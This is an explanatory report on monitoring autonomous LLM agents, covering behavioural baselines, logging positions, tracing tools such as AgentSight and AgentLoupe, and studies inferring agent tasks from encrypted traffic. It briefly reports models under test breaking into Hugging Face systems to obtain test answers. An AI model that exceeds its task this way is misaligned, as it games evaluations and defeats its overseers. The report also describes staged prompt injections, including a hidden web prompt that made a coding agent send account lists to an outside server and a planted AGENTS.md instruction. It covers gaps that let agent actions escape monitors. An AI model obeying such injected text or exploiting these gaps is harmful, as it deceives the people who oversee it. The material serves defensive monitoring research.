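# Behavioural baselines for monitoring requests from autonomous LLM agents

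## What is a behavioural baseline for an LLM agent?

A behavioural baseline is a model of the expected behaviour of a person, a machine or a program. A security monitor compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Companies have long monitored their employees' accounts this way, and many now want to monitor large language model (LLM) agents too. An LLM agent is a program in which the model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result before choosing the next. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

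An agent leaves a record of the messages it sends to the model and the actions it takes on the replies. Monitoring assumes that this record looks different when an outsider has tricked the agent or when the agent has strayed from its job. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as expected behaviour, which is less obvious for agents than for people.

### One task, step by step

Suppose an employee asks a company's bookkeeping agent to "summarise the March invoices and email the total to Dana in accounts". The agent program puts this task in an LLM request, a message to the model that also contains the developer's standing instructions, any earlier steps and a list of available tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such requests for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a bookkeeping agent could build them in much the same way. Each tool has a name, a description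 and a set of arguments it accepts. Some tools are part of the agent program, while others come from separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents call external tools.

The model can only return output to the agent program, so it cannot open a file itself. Its output is either a final answer or a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the first reply might call `list_files` with the argument `invoices/march`. The agent program runs the tool, then sends a second request containing everything in the first plus the call and its result. The folder holds three invoices, so the next three replies each contain a call to `read_file`. The fifth reply calls `send_email`, with Dana's address and the total as arguments. The sixth is an ordinary message to the employee with no tool call, which ends the loop.

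That makes six requests and five tool calls from one typed sentence, and the employee had no part in requests two to six. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), which analyses traces from Microsoft 365 applications, draws the line in the same place: a user initiates the first model call, and the program issues the later ones without new human input. Together the requests and tool calls of one run on one task make up a session. (Engineers who study server load often use the word for a longer conversation that can span several tasks.)

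Real tasks vary widely in the number of requests they take. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a two-week trace of 11.7 million requests from a large commercial agent platform in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*. The median task took two requests, but about 1% of the tasks started by people took 39 or more. The median request was about 70,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and the median reply was 188. Much of a long request repeats earlier ones. Bolin explains that each prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the last request of a session contains nearly the whole history. However, if the conversation outgrows a limit, the program replaces the history with a compressed version.

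The company may route this traffic through a gateway, a server that requests or tool calls pass through and that can record them. The record consists of metadata, which describes an event (the tool's name, the length of a message, the time), and content, which is the text of prompts, arguments and results. A monitor elsewhere on the network may be able to record only the size, timing, direction and destination of encrypted packets. The monitor builds its baseline from whatever it can record. A baseline for the bookkeeping agent might be that the agent reads files in one folder, makes four to twenty tool calls a session and emails a handful of known addresses.

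### From Denning's model to UEBA

The method is much older than LLMs. In 1987 Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that many later systems drew on. She assumed that someone who breaks into a computer will use it abnormally, so the break-in should show up in the ordinary usage logs. In her model, a system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new log entry with that user's profile, reports entries that fall far outside it, and updates the profile as it goes.

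The simplest test for a quantity such as files downloaded per day is a z-score. It is today's value minus the user's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the value normally varies. An employee who averages 40 downloads with a standard deviation of 10, and who makes 90 one day, has a z-score of 5. Because the test doesn't rely on descriptions of known attacks, it can catch new ones. However, a high score shows only that the behaviour is unusual, not that it did any harm.

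User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), a term the research firm Gartner introduced in 2015, refers to commercial products that grew out of this idea. "Entity" covers devices and applications as well as people. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* describes how such products compare a user's behaviour with the user's own history and with that of the user's peers. Someone in marketing who starts retrieving customers' credit card records stands out from their peers even if the product has little history for them. Many products add points to a risk score for each anomaly and alert the security team only once the score passes a threshold.

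The profile tracks different behaviour for people and software. The detectors in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) flag a person for using a new device or application, or for being active at an hour when they almost never work. For non-human identities, which are the accounts software uses to log in, the detectors look for data sent to a new destination, a new connection between services or an abnormal volume of calls.

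### Why agents fit the method badly

An LLM agent is software that does the sort of work people do, and it doesn't quite fit the profile of either, most plainly in its working hours. Zheng and colleagues found that tasks started by people followed the working day, while automatically started tasks, 36% of the total, were spread fairly evenly around the clock. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) mentions an agent that was active on a code-hosting site for 56 hours without a break. An alarm for 3 a.m. activity that makes sense for an accountant would go off every night for an agent.

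Agents also send requests in bursts, because after each reply the program can send the next request as soon as the tool has finished. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the median gap between an agent's requests was close to zero, against 2 to 5 seconds for interactive use by people. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests in an automatic tool loop started a median of 8.3 seconds apart, half the interval for requests that carried a user's message. The figures from the two systems differ, but agents sent requests faster in both, and they would constantly exceed volume limits tuned to people.

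Permissions are a harder problem because an agent often borrows them. Hunt, an executive at Securonix, which sells behavioural analytics, notes in *Bringing agents into the picture* that agents may work under their own access rights or inherit a user's. If an agent inherits a user's rights, the log may record its actions under that user's name. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers agents that staff run without approval, describes a "behavioural twin", a program that runs the same script as an agent, through the same command shell and with the same pattern of connections, but contacts a different remote service. A detector that ignores the identity of that service must flag both or miss the agent. Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether the organisation authorised the tool, because that is a matter of identity and policy.

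An agent's behaviour also varies because it chooses its own steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required facts from several paragraphs. The agent had three tools: search, retrieve and finish. Even so, ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. This was ordinary variation, not a sign of a security problem. A bookkeeping agent with thirty tools has many more ways to vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates variation in the order of tool names from variation in their arguments, and hypothesises that the names vary much less. If so, a baseline of names would be easier to learn than one of arguments.

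Still, an agent that does one scheduled job may well be more predictable than any employee. In Zheng and colleagues' data, automatically started tasks varied less in size than tasks started by people, and most of the recurring ones belonged to groups that repeated at least every half hour. The unpredictable agents are mostly general-purpose ones, which get a different instruction each time.

### Two meanings of "expected"

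Expected behaviour can mean what an agent usually does or what its current task calls for. Denning's profiles and most of UEBA are based on habit. Habit is a fair stand-in for the job when an employee's duties change slowly, but an agent may get unrelated instructions ten minutes apart, so its usual behaviour can be a poor guide to what its current task requires.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent ends most sessions by emailing its summary to the company's outside accountant. One day the employee suspects the accountant of overcharging and asks for a private summary of the accountant's own bills. The agent writes it and emails it to the accountant as usual. A monitor that only checks for departures from the agent's habits would miss this mistake, because the tool, the address and the session length are all normal.

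On another day an invoice arrives in yen and the employee wants the total in pounds. The agent calls a currency converter it has never used, on a server it has never contacted. The call is unusual but appropriate, and a monitor that checks requests against the agent's habits would probably flag it.

Security teams see both errors when they monitor people. IBM gives the example of an employee who sets off alarms by moving huge amounts of sensitive data between clouds as part of a planned migration. Its example of the opposite error is a vendor that simulates data breaches at every product demonstration until the software learns to treat breaches as normal.

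A monitor needs information about an agent's task to judge whether an action fits it. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) points out that a log entry shows that an agent opened a file, but the assignment is needed to tell whether the agent had a reason to open it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) likewise argues that detecting employees who abuse their access requires knowing the person's role, the current task and the data involved, in order to tell malice from unusual but legitimate behaviour. It adds that detectors without this context produce more false alarms than analysts can review.

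An agent's first LLM request often states its task. From that request and later ones, a monitor can form an expected intent, which is the purpose it attributes to the agent. One way to do this is with an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the session and rates whether the actions fit the task. Expected intent is an inference, so it may not match what the model is actually trying to do. It can also be wrong because the instruction was vague. For example, "sort out the March invoices" might or might not include paying them.

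A baseline built from an agent's habits becomes inaccurate as the agent's behaviour changes over time, which is called drift. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, written by an executive of the security vendor Exabeam, recommends both keeping a baseline for each agent and checking the agent's actions against its objective. However, 43.6% of the 525 security professionals in a vendor's survey had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*.

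### What monitors look for

The harms in question have different causes, and some involve no attacker.

- Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. A supplier's invoice could contain a line in white type telling the agent to forward every invoice to an outside address. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, put the hijacking of an agent's goal first on their list of risks, and cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.
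- Falsified tool results are a neighbouring problem, which *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists among attacks on tools. If someone tampers with the accounting server so that it returns a fraudster's bank details, the agent may carry out its task faithfully and pay the wrong account.
- Stolen credentials let an outsider act under the agent's name. The outsider may not need the agent to be running, in which case tool calls appear with no LLM request before them.
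- An agent can exceed its task without any outside interference. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.
- A user can misuse an agent, for instance by asking the bookkeeping agent for colleagues' salaries. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* counts the detection of misuse patterns among the purposes of monitoring. Here the action fits the instruction perfectly and the instruction is the problem, so a check against the task alone would let it through.

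From the outside, an attacker working through an agent can be hard to distinguish from a company's own agent pushing against its limits. An executive at the security firm AttackIQ says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that the two might not behave very differently.

### How to score a detector

To test a detector, researchers run it on sessions they already know to be harmful or harmless and count the results. The invented counts below are for a detector that has examined 1,000 sessions.

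| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful (16 of 65, or about 25%). Precision is low here despite the low false positive rate because harmless sessions far outnumber harmful ones. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of sessions. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless sessions, the same detector would flag 400 harmful and 25 harmless sessions, and its precision would be 94%.

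Many detectors give each session a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful sessions but also more harmless ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The sessions in the table form 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless session. If the harmful session had the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUROC would be 0.90.

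AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harm is, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to the number of false alarms. Mehta's experiment gives a real example, with wrong answers instead of harmful sessions. Disagreement between repeated runs predicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors with an AUROC of 0.62. At the chosen threshold, recall was 64% and precision was 24%. Flagging every question would have given a precision of about 18%, because the model got that share of the questions wrong.

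## What can a monitor see, and from where?

What a monitor can learn about an agent depends on where the company collects the data. When the bookkeeping agent emails Dana, a network tap records encrypted packets going to a mail service. A gateway may record the whole `send_email` call, and the operating system records that a process opened a connection. The model provider learns of the email when the agent program reports the tool's result in the next LLM request.

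| Observation point | What it records | What encryption hides | Agents covered | Who must cooperate | Private data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Size, timing, direction and destination of packets | Prompts, replies, tool names and arguments | Any agent whose traffic crosses that network | The network's operator | Which services staff and agents contact, and when |
| Gateway | Requests or tool calls sent through it, with their content | Nothing in the traffic it decrypts | Agents set up to use it | Whoever configures the agents | Prompts, tool arguments and results, including quoted files |
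| Tracing in the agent program | The model calls and tool calls the developer chose to record | Nothing, since the program handles plain text | Agents that contain tracing code | The agent's developer | Anything from token counts to whole conversations |
| Operating-system kernel | Processes, files and connections | Message text, unless probes copy it before encryption | Agents on machines with the probes installed | The machine's administrator | Commands and file paths, plus prompts if the probes copy them |
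| Model provider | Every request to its models, and every reply | Nothing sent to the model | All customers' agents that use its models | The provider | Conversations from many companies |

### What each position misses

Agents normally reach a model over TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS web addresses. A network tap therefore records no prompts or tool names, although packet sizes and timing can still give clues about the task. The tap's main advantage is that it needs no help from the agents' developers, but it is poor at telling agents apart. Help Net Security reports one security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might have the traffic from such an episode and still struggle to tell which agent produced it.

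A gateway can read encrypted messages because the agent connects to the gateway, which decrypts each message and opens its own connection to the destination. It can only read traffic that the agent sends through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool server over HTTP, a program started on the same machine or a job scheduled for later. The paper then shows which routes a security control could check from each position.

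A basic gateway for HTTP tool calls covers one of the 15 routes. It covers three if the company also sends it the calls to local tool servers, which otherwise never touch the network. Checks inside the agent program cover five, and they receive the tool's name, its arguments and the session. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs open files and connections, covers 13. However, it receives only low-level details such as a file path or network address, without the tool name or session, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs.

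A real product may cover much less than its position allows. Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions on a machine running ActPlane, a kernel-level control. ActPlane checked seven of them and missed the other eight (all seven tool calls and one message sent straight to the network) because it had no hooks for them. The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 routes, so the counts for the other 11 come from analysing the designs.

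Tracing code inside the agent program has the most context, but it usually records nothing outside that program. If the agent runs a shell command that starts a script, the trace may contain the command but not what the script did. The agent may also be able to change its own log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed offered any protection against undetected changes to the record. One such protection is a hash chain, where each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering one entry breaks the links after it. In the paper's tests, checking actions before they ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

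The model provider receives the text of every request, but it learns what happened on the customer's machine only from what the agent program reports back. If a script uploads a file, the next request might not mention it. When the provider hosts the agent, the agent acts on the provider's servers, where the customer's own network taps and kernel probes can't record its actions.

### The fields in an OpenTelemetry trace

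OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, one timed step of a longer trace. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes the standard's conventions for generative AI, which give each agent run, model call and tool call its own span. The bookkeeping agent's session would produce twelve spans, one for the run, six for the model calls and five for the tool calls.

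OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out which fields belong in the span for a run. These are the ones of most use to a monitor:

| Field | What it holds | When the program should record it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Type of step, such as `invoke_agent` | Always |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Model provider | Always |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model requested | If available |
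| `gen_ai.agent.id` | Identifier of the agent | If applicable |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Identifier of the conversation | If available |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Length of prompt and reply | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Why the model stopped | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Developer's standing instructions | Only if someone opts in |
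| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Text of prompts and replies | Only if someone opts in |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Tools on offer to the model | Only if someone opts in |

The wider list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* adds fields for a tool's name and for the arguments and result of a call. *Gen AI* warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and that prompts and replies probably do.

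By default, a standard trace is mostly metadata. It might record that a run used 70,000 input tokens, but it won't include the user's instruction unless someone has turned on message recording. Without the instruction, a monitor can model the agent's usual behaviour but has little basis for inferring what the agent is supposed to do in a given run. A company has to decide whether message content improves detection enough to justify storing it.

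The conventions also still have the status "Development" and have moved to their own repository, so field names may change. They mostly describe information available to the agent program. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a model call as a client's call to a model or service, and the application supplies the agent's name and description.

### Which agent, which user, which task?

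The quality of an agent's baseline is limited by how well the company can tell that agent's actions from everyone else's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", under which people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Ordinary logs are often not enough to establish this.

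When a log records an agent's actions under the user's name, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes adding a credential that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. Naming only the type of agent is not enough, because a company may run fifty copies of its bookkeeping agent at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each copy its own identifier so that investigators can tell which one took an action.

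Monitoring is harder when a coordinating agent passes part of a task to a second agent, which may then call a third. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a working system in which each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request must join the logs of all the agents it reached. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that every agent in the chain can have a valid identity even when the final action can no longer be traced to the person's task. OAuth, the usual standard for granting a program limited access to an account, handles a single handover well. According to *AI Identity* (2026), however, no protocol can prove which person authorised an action three or four handovers later.

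Even with one agent and one user, it can be unclear which task an action belongs to. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, give an example with five log entries, in which an agent reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads another document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. The entries fall within a short time, and each has a different trace identifier. Grouping them by time gives one task, by tool gives two, and by trace gives five. All three groupings fit the log because it doesn't record which task each entry served. Mishra and Sharad prove that whenever no field records the task, different assignments of actions to tasks can produce exactly the same log.

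One paper argues that a session identifier isn't enough to group events by task, because retries can create several sessions for one task and agents that work together may each start their own. A flat identifier also can't show that one agent's session arose from another's. In the paper's simulations, only 60–80% of events carried a trace identifier. Grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% of a task's events when the agent used several tools in parallel, and 4% when it kept retrying steps. The median was 100% in a workload with cooperating agents, but only because the simulation gave each task a single connected trace.

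Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk, propose recording the task as the action happens. Their gateway labels each tool call with the authenticated user, the agent and an identifier for the task's authorisation. If an agent delegates work, the new authorisation refers to the one it came from. The gateway doesn't need to read prompts, and in a small deployment it added 247 bytes to each event and under 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. It recovered tasks perfectly in the experiments because it records them by design, so the simulations in effect measure how badly the alternatives do. The gateway records nothing about actions that bypass it.

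### AgentSight: linking a reply to its effects

Records of an agent's conversation with its model and of activity on its machine are each incomplete. For example, the conversation record might show a successful call to run a script, and the system log might show a shell writing to a file, but neither would show that the script came from a hidden instruction. The monitor in *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects both records on the agent's machine and joins them.

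AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to chosen events in the kernel or in other software. The kernel checks each program for safety before running it. To capture LLM traffic, AgentSight attaches probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions that agent programs typically use to send and receive encrypted data. The probes copy requests just before the encryption library encrypts them and replies just after it decrypts them. AgentSight can therefore read the traffic without breaking the encryption or requiring changes to the agent.

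Other probes record events in the kernel, such as a process starting, a file opening or a program connecting to a network address. A busy machine produces a vast number of these, so AgentSight keeps only those from the agent's process and the processes it started, directly or indirectly.

It then uses three clues to link a model's reply to the events that the reply caused:

- Process ancestry connects an action to the agent even if several other programs stand between them. If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a compiler, the compiler's actions still count as the agent's.
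- Timing connects a reply to actions that follow it closely. The window is 100–500 milliseconds.
- Matching arguments connect a file name, web address or command in the reply to the same text in a later system event.

Suppose a reply tells the agent to open `march_total.csv`, and 80 milliseconds later a process descended from the agent opens a file of that name. The timing, process ancestry and file name all match, so it is fairly safe to link the reply to the file being opened. Timing alone would be weaker evidence, because an agent can have several programs running at once.

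Finally, AgentSight prompts a second LLM with the joined record and instructions to act as a security analyst. This LLM judge writes an assessment with a confidence score. It runs in the background, so the agent doesn't wait for the assessment.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks. Running time rose by 3.4% for getting to know a code repository (from 127.98 to 132.33 seconds), 4.9% for writing code (22.54 to 23.64) and 0.4% for compiling a repository (92.40 to 92.72). The paper's claim of "less than 3%" is based on the mean of 2.9%, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. An agent's running time varies anyway, so differences of a second or so are not very precise.

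The AgentSight paper tests detection with a staged prompt injection. A coding agent was told to download and build a software project, whose instructions sent it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server as a supposed step of the build. AgentSight recorded the sequence from the page visit to the transfer and merged 521 events into 37. The LLM judge gave the session a high attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

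This is good evidence that the two records can be joined and that a judge can make sense of the result, but it is weak evidence about detection. The case study covers one attack and gives no false positive rate, because it includes no comparable set of harmless sessions. A judge that called every session an attack would have done just as well. The paper's other two case studies are about wasted effort. In one, an agent repeated a failing web search, and in the other, six coding agents working as a team delayed each other by locking files.

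AgentSight also can't follow every agent from the kernel. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation for the current software, live capture with eBPF requires Linux and administrator rights. Some agents, including Claude Code, carry their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the right functions inside the agent's program file. It can't use eBPF to follow Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so it reads the session files that Cursor saves and again depends on the agent's own records. According to the documentation, users should treat AgentSight's files as sensitive because they can contain prompts, replies, file paths and message headers.

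### AgentLoupe: following effects that come later

A 500-millisecond window misses an effect that occurs an hour later. Suppose a compromised agent writes a harmful script, schedules it to run every hour, and then exits. The system's scheduler, which is not a descendant of the agent, starts the script, so neither timing nor process ancestry connects the script to the LLM reply that led to it.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to the processes, files and network connections an agent uses. Like AgentSight, it uses eBPF to copy LLM traffic before encryption. When it detects a new, independent prompt, it creates a numbered label and assigns it to the part of the agent program that sent the prompt. The label then spreads by fixed rules. A process passes its label to any process it starts and any file it writes, and a process that later opens or runs the file picks up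 the label. Sockets, the objects programs use to handle network connections, carry labels in a similar way.

In the example, the script keeps the label it got when the agent wrote it. The scheduler can run the script an hour or a month later, and the label still identifies the LLM exchange that produced it. A new prompt starts a new label so that one label doesn't spread over everything the agent does. If the process already carried an older label, AgentLoupe records a link between the two.

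Bao and colleagues tried this on two staged attacks. In the first, which used a scheduled script, AgentLoupe traced an outgoing connection back through the scheduler and the script to the original request, using 165 log entries from five LLM exchanges. In the second, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start work. In a later session, an agent read the file and followed the instruction when the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file's label. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both links. This seems right, but they leave a side-by-side test on such cases to future work.

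The extra tracking takes a little more time. Over five runs of each task, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time for understanding a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling, so the "below 8%" figure describes the average. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same machine. With label-spreading switched off, compiling with AgentLoupe was 0.1% faster than compiling with no monitor, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

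A company that doesn't want to store prompts can still follow files and processes. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel monitor that marks an agent's processes, then the files they write, then the programs that read those files, without reading any LLM traffic. The monitor added 0.2–3.5% to running times. In a controlled test, it recovered a chain of events across processes that was missing from the agent program's own trace. However, it can't connect a file to a particular prompt, only to the agent.

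Labels can also spread too far. A nightly backup program that opens every file the agent has written could pick up the agent's labels, even though the agent had no influence on the backup. Agent-Warden deliberately labels too widely. When a process ends, it marks the parent process as affected whether or not data passed between them. AgentLoupe lets users exclude noisy files and set labels to expire, but if a label expires too early, the link to a delayed attack could be lost. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often their labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

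## How much do network packets reveal about an agent's task?

Network packets often reveal which agent is running and roughly what kind of work it is doing, even when encryption hides the content of its messages. It is much harder to tell from packets whether the work is harmful, except when the harm takes place over the network itself.

### Why encrypted traffic still carries information

TLS hides the text of a message but not its approximate length, its timing or its destination address. In the bookkeeping agent's session, the first request goes to the model provider as a run of packets, and a short reply comes back. The agent then reads an invoice. If the file is on the same machine, this creates no traffic, but the next request is longer by roughly the length of the invoice, because each request repeats the history. After the fifth reply, the machine connects to a mail service. Someone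 who saw only the packets could reasonably guess that an agent had read a few documents and sent a message, but would learn nothing about March, invoices or Dana.

Different tools also produce different network traffic. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares two tools in Claude Code. The web search tool sends the search to the model provider, so nearly all the traffic is between the agent and the provider. The page-fetching tool downloads the page to the agent's own machine, so the tap also records a lookup of the site's address and the download.

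The sizes and timing of packets also leak information about the model's replies. Many services send each token of text as soon as the model produces it, so packet sizes depend on the lengths of the words, and the gaps between packets depend on the model's speed. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used these patterns to guess the topics of conversations with 28 models. They report high precision even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For many models, precision was 100% on topics such as money laundering, although recall was only 5–20%. Padding the packets, sending tokens in batches and adding fake packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. *NetEcho* (2025) tries to reconstruct both prompts and replies. It reports an average success rate of 95%, by its own measure, against services that already had defences.

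Much of the useful information is in bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. An outgoing burst corresponds roughly to a request and an incoming burst to part or all of a reply, so the sequence of bursts roughly follows the steps of the agent's loop. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, trained a classifier to tell which of ten models had answered a prompt. It was right 95.7% of the time using all 168 traffic measurements, 94.2% using only the burst measurements, and 30.2% using only the total volume in each direction. A monitor that logs only the number of bytes per connection therefore loses most of this information.

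### AgentPrint: recognising the agent

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built AgentPrint, a system that guesses which agent a person is using from encrypted traffic. They tested it on 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. Because GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, someone intercepting traffic near the user can record only what passes between the browser and OpenAI, plus anything else the browser loads. The tools still affect the pattern of this traffic. When a GPT makes an image, for example, the browser receives some text and then, after a pause, a large burst of data.

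AgentPrint works in three steps:

1. The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each GPT, partly by asking the GPT what it could do, and chose them to trigger its special functions. A program submitted the prompts through a browser while another recorded the packets. The final dataset had 7,311 recordings of the 50 GPTs.
2. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time windows of equal length. For every window it counts the packets and the bytes in each direction, which turns a recording of any length into a table of 7,200 numbers.
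3. A convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to find patterns in images, learns which tables come from which GPT.

Zhang and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each GPT and averaged the scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. AgentPrint scored 0.866 using all the browser's traffic and 0.824 using only the traffic to OpenAI. When they added recordings of 166 other GPTs, which AgentPrint had to recognise as unfamiliar, the scores fell slightly, to 0.848 and 0.812. GPTs that ran code or generated images were the easiest to recognise, and AgentPrint tended to confuse those that mostly produced plain text.

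AgentPrint also classified what a GPT was doing into five broad categories, such as analysing a document or making an image. The paper reports an F1 of 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix. Both scores are high for a method that reads no content.

These are good results under favourable conditions. Each recording contained one agent and no unrelated browsing, and the prompts brought out what was distinctive about each GPT. If someone asks an email-writing GPT a casual question about their health, it will probably answer only in text, like most other GPTs. A company could use something like AgentPrint to find out whether its staff are using an agent it hasn't approved, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it could detect when a familiar agent starts to misbehave.

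AgentPrint is mainly a warning about privacy. Repeated visits to a medical diagnosis agent, for example, suggest something about the user's health. Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. The correct occupation category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for 3,306 simulated users in jobs where LLMs are especially useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real people.

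The result for real people is weaker than it looks. The 49 participants chose in a survey which agents they would use, and the researchers simulated AgentPrint's mistakes instead of recording anyone's traffic. Of the 49, 33 worked as managers, as technologists, or as clerks and service workers, so naming those three categories for everyone would have scored 67%.

### From the agent to the task

A company usually knows which agents it has approved and wants to know what they are doing. Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether network traffic reveals this, using teams of two to five agents and ten categories of task that included coding, bargaining and contract analysis. Their classifier used 247 measurements of the traffic between the agents and the model, and identified the category with a balanced accuracy (recall averaged over the categories) of about 85%, against 10% for guessing. The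 most informative measurement was the size of the larger outgoing bursts, which fits with different tasks needing prompts of different lengths.

When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every measurement of size, the classifier still scored 54–59% using the timing of the traffic. It also did fairly well with traffic from just one team member, scoring 66.5% or 78.0% depending on how the team was organised.

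However, the classifier's accuracy depended heavily on how the team was organised. In one layout every agent could talk to every other, and in the other a central planner coordinated them. Accuracy was 83% when the classifier was trained and tested on the same layout, but 52% when it was trained on one and tested on the other. A company that reorganises its agents could therefore make a packet-level baseline much less accurate, even if the agents' work stays the same. The experiment was also unusually clean, because all the agents used the same small model on a local server. Delays on a real network would vary more.

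The destinations of an agent's packets can reveal more about its task than their sizes and timings. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that answer a question by searching the web and reading many pages. Such an agent visits 70–140 domains per question. An agent researching reproductive health might visit clinics, support forums and medical sites, and the list of domain names reveals the subject even though the pages are encrypted.

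Jeong and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a user's question from which domains the agent contacted and when. By their own measure of similarity, it recovered over 73% of the question's functional and domain knowledge. The attack remained effective when they hid or obscured 40% of the record. A company's firewall could use the same method to infer an agent's expected intent without decrypting anything. The method would work less well on the bookkeeping agent, which contacts the same two or three services regardless of what the invoices contain.

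The method is useful to a company's security team but intrudes on the privacy of its staff, because monitoring is not anonymous even when it records only packets. Over several sessions, Jeong and colleagues inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits of simulated users. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) describes a related experiment in which agents browsed real websites as fifteen invented personas, and packet metadata gave clues to which persona was browsing.

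### The ANT benchmark: recognising harm

The most direct test of packet-level monitoring for security is ANT, the dataset that Li and colleagues published in October 2026. It contains 3,114 sessions, covering 20 tasks in five scenarios:

- writing, fixing and analysing code
- answering general questions
- assessing scientific evidence
- operating applications such as websites and calendars
- misusing the agent for cyberattacks

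Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) carried out the tasks with five models. Each session ran in its own virtual network, so its packets didn't mix with those of other sessions, as they would on an office network.

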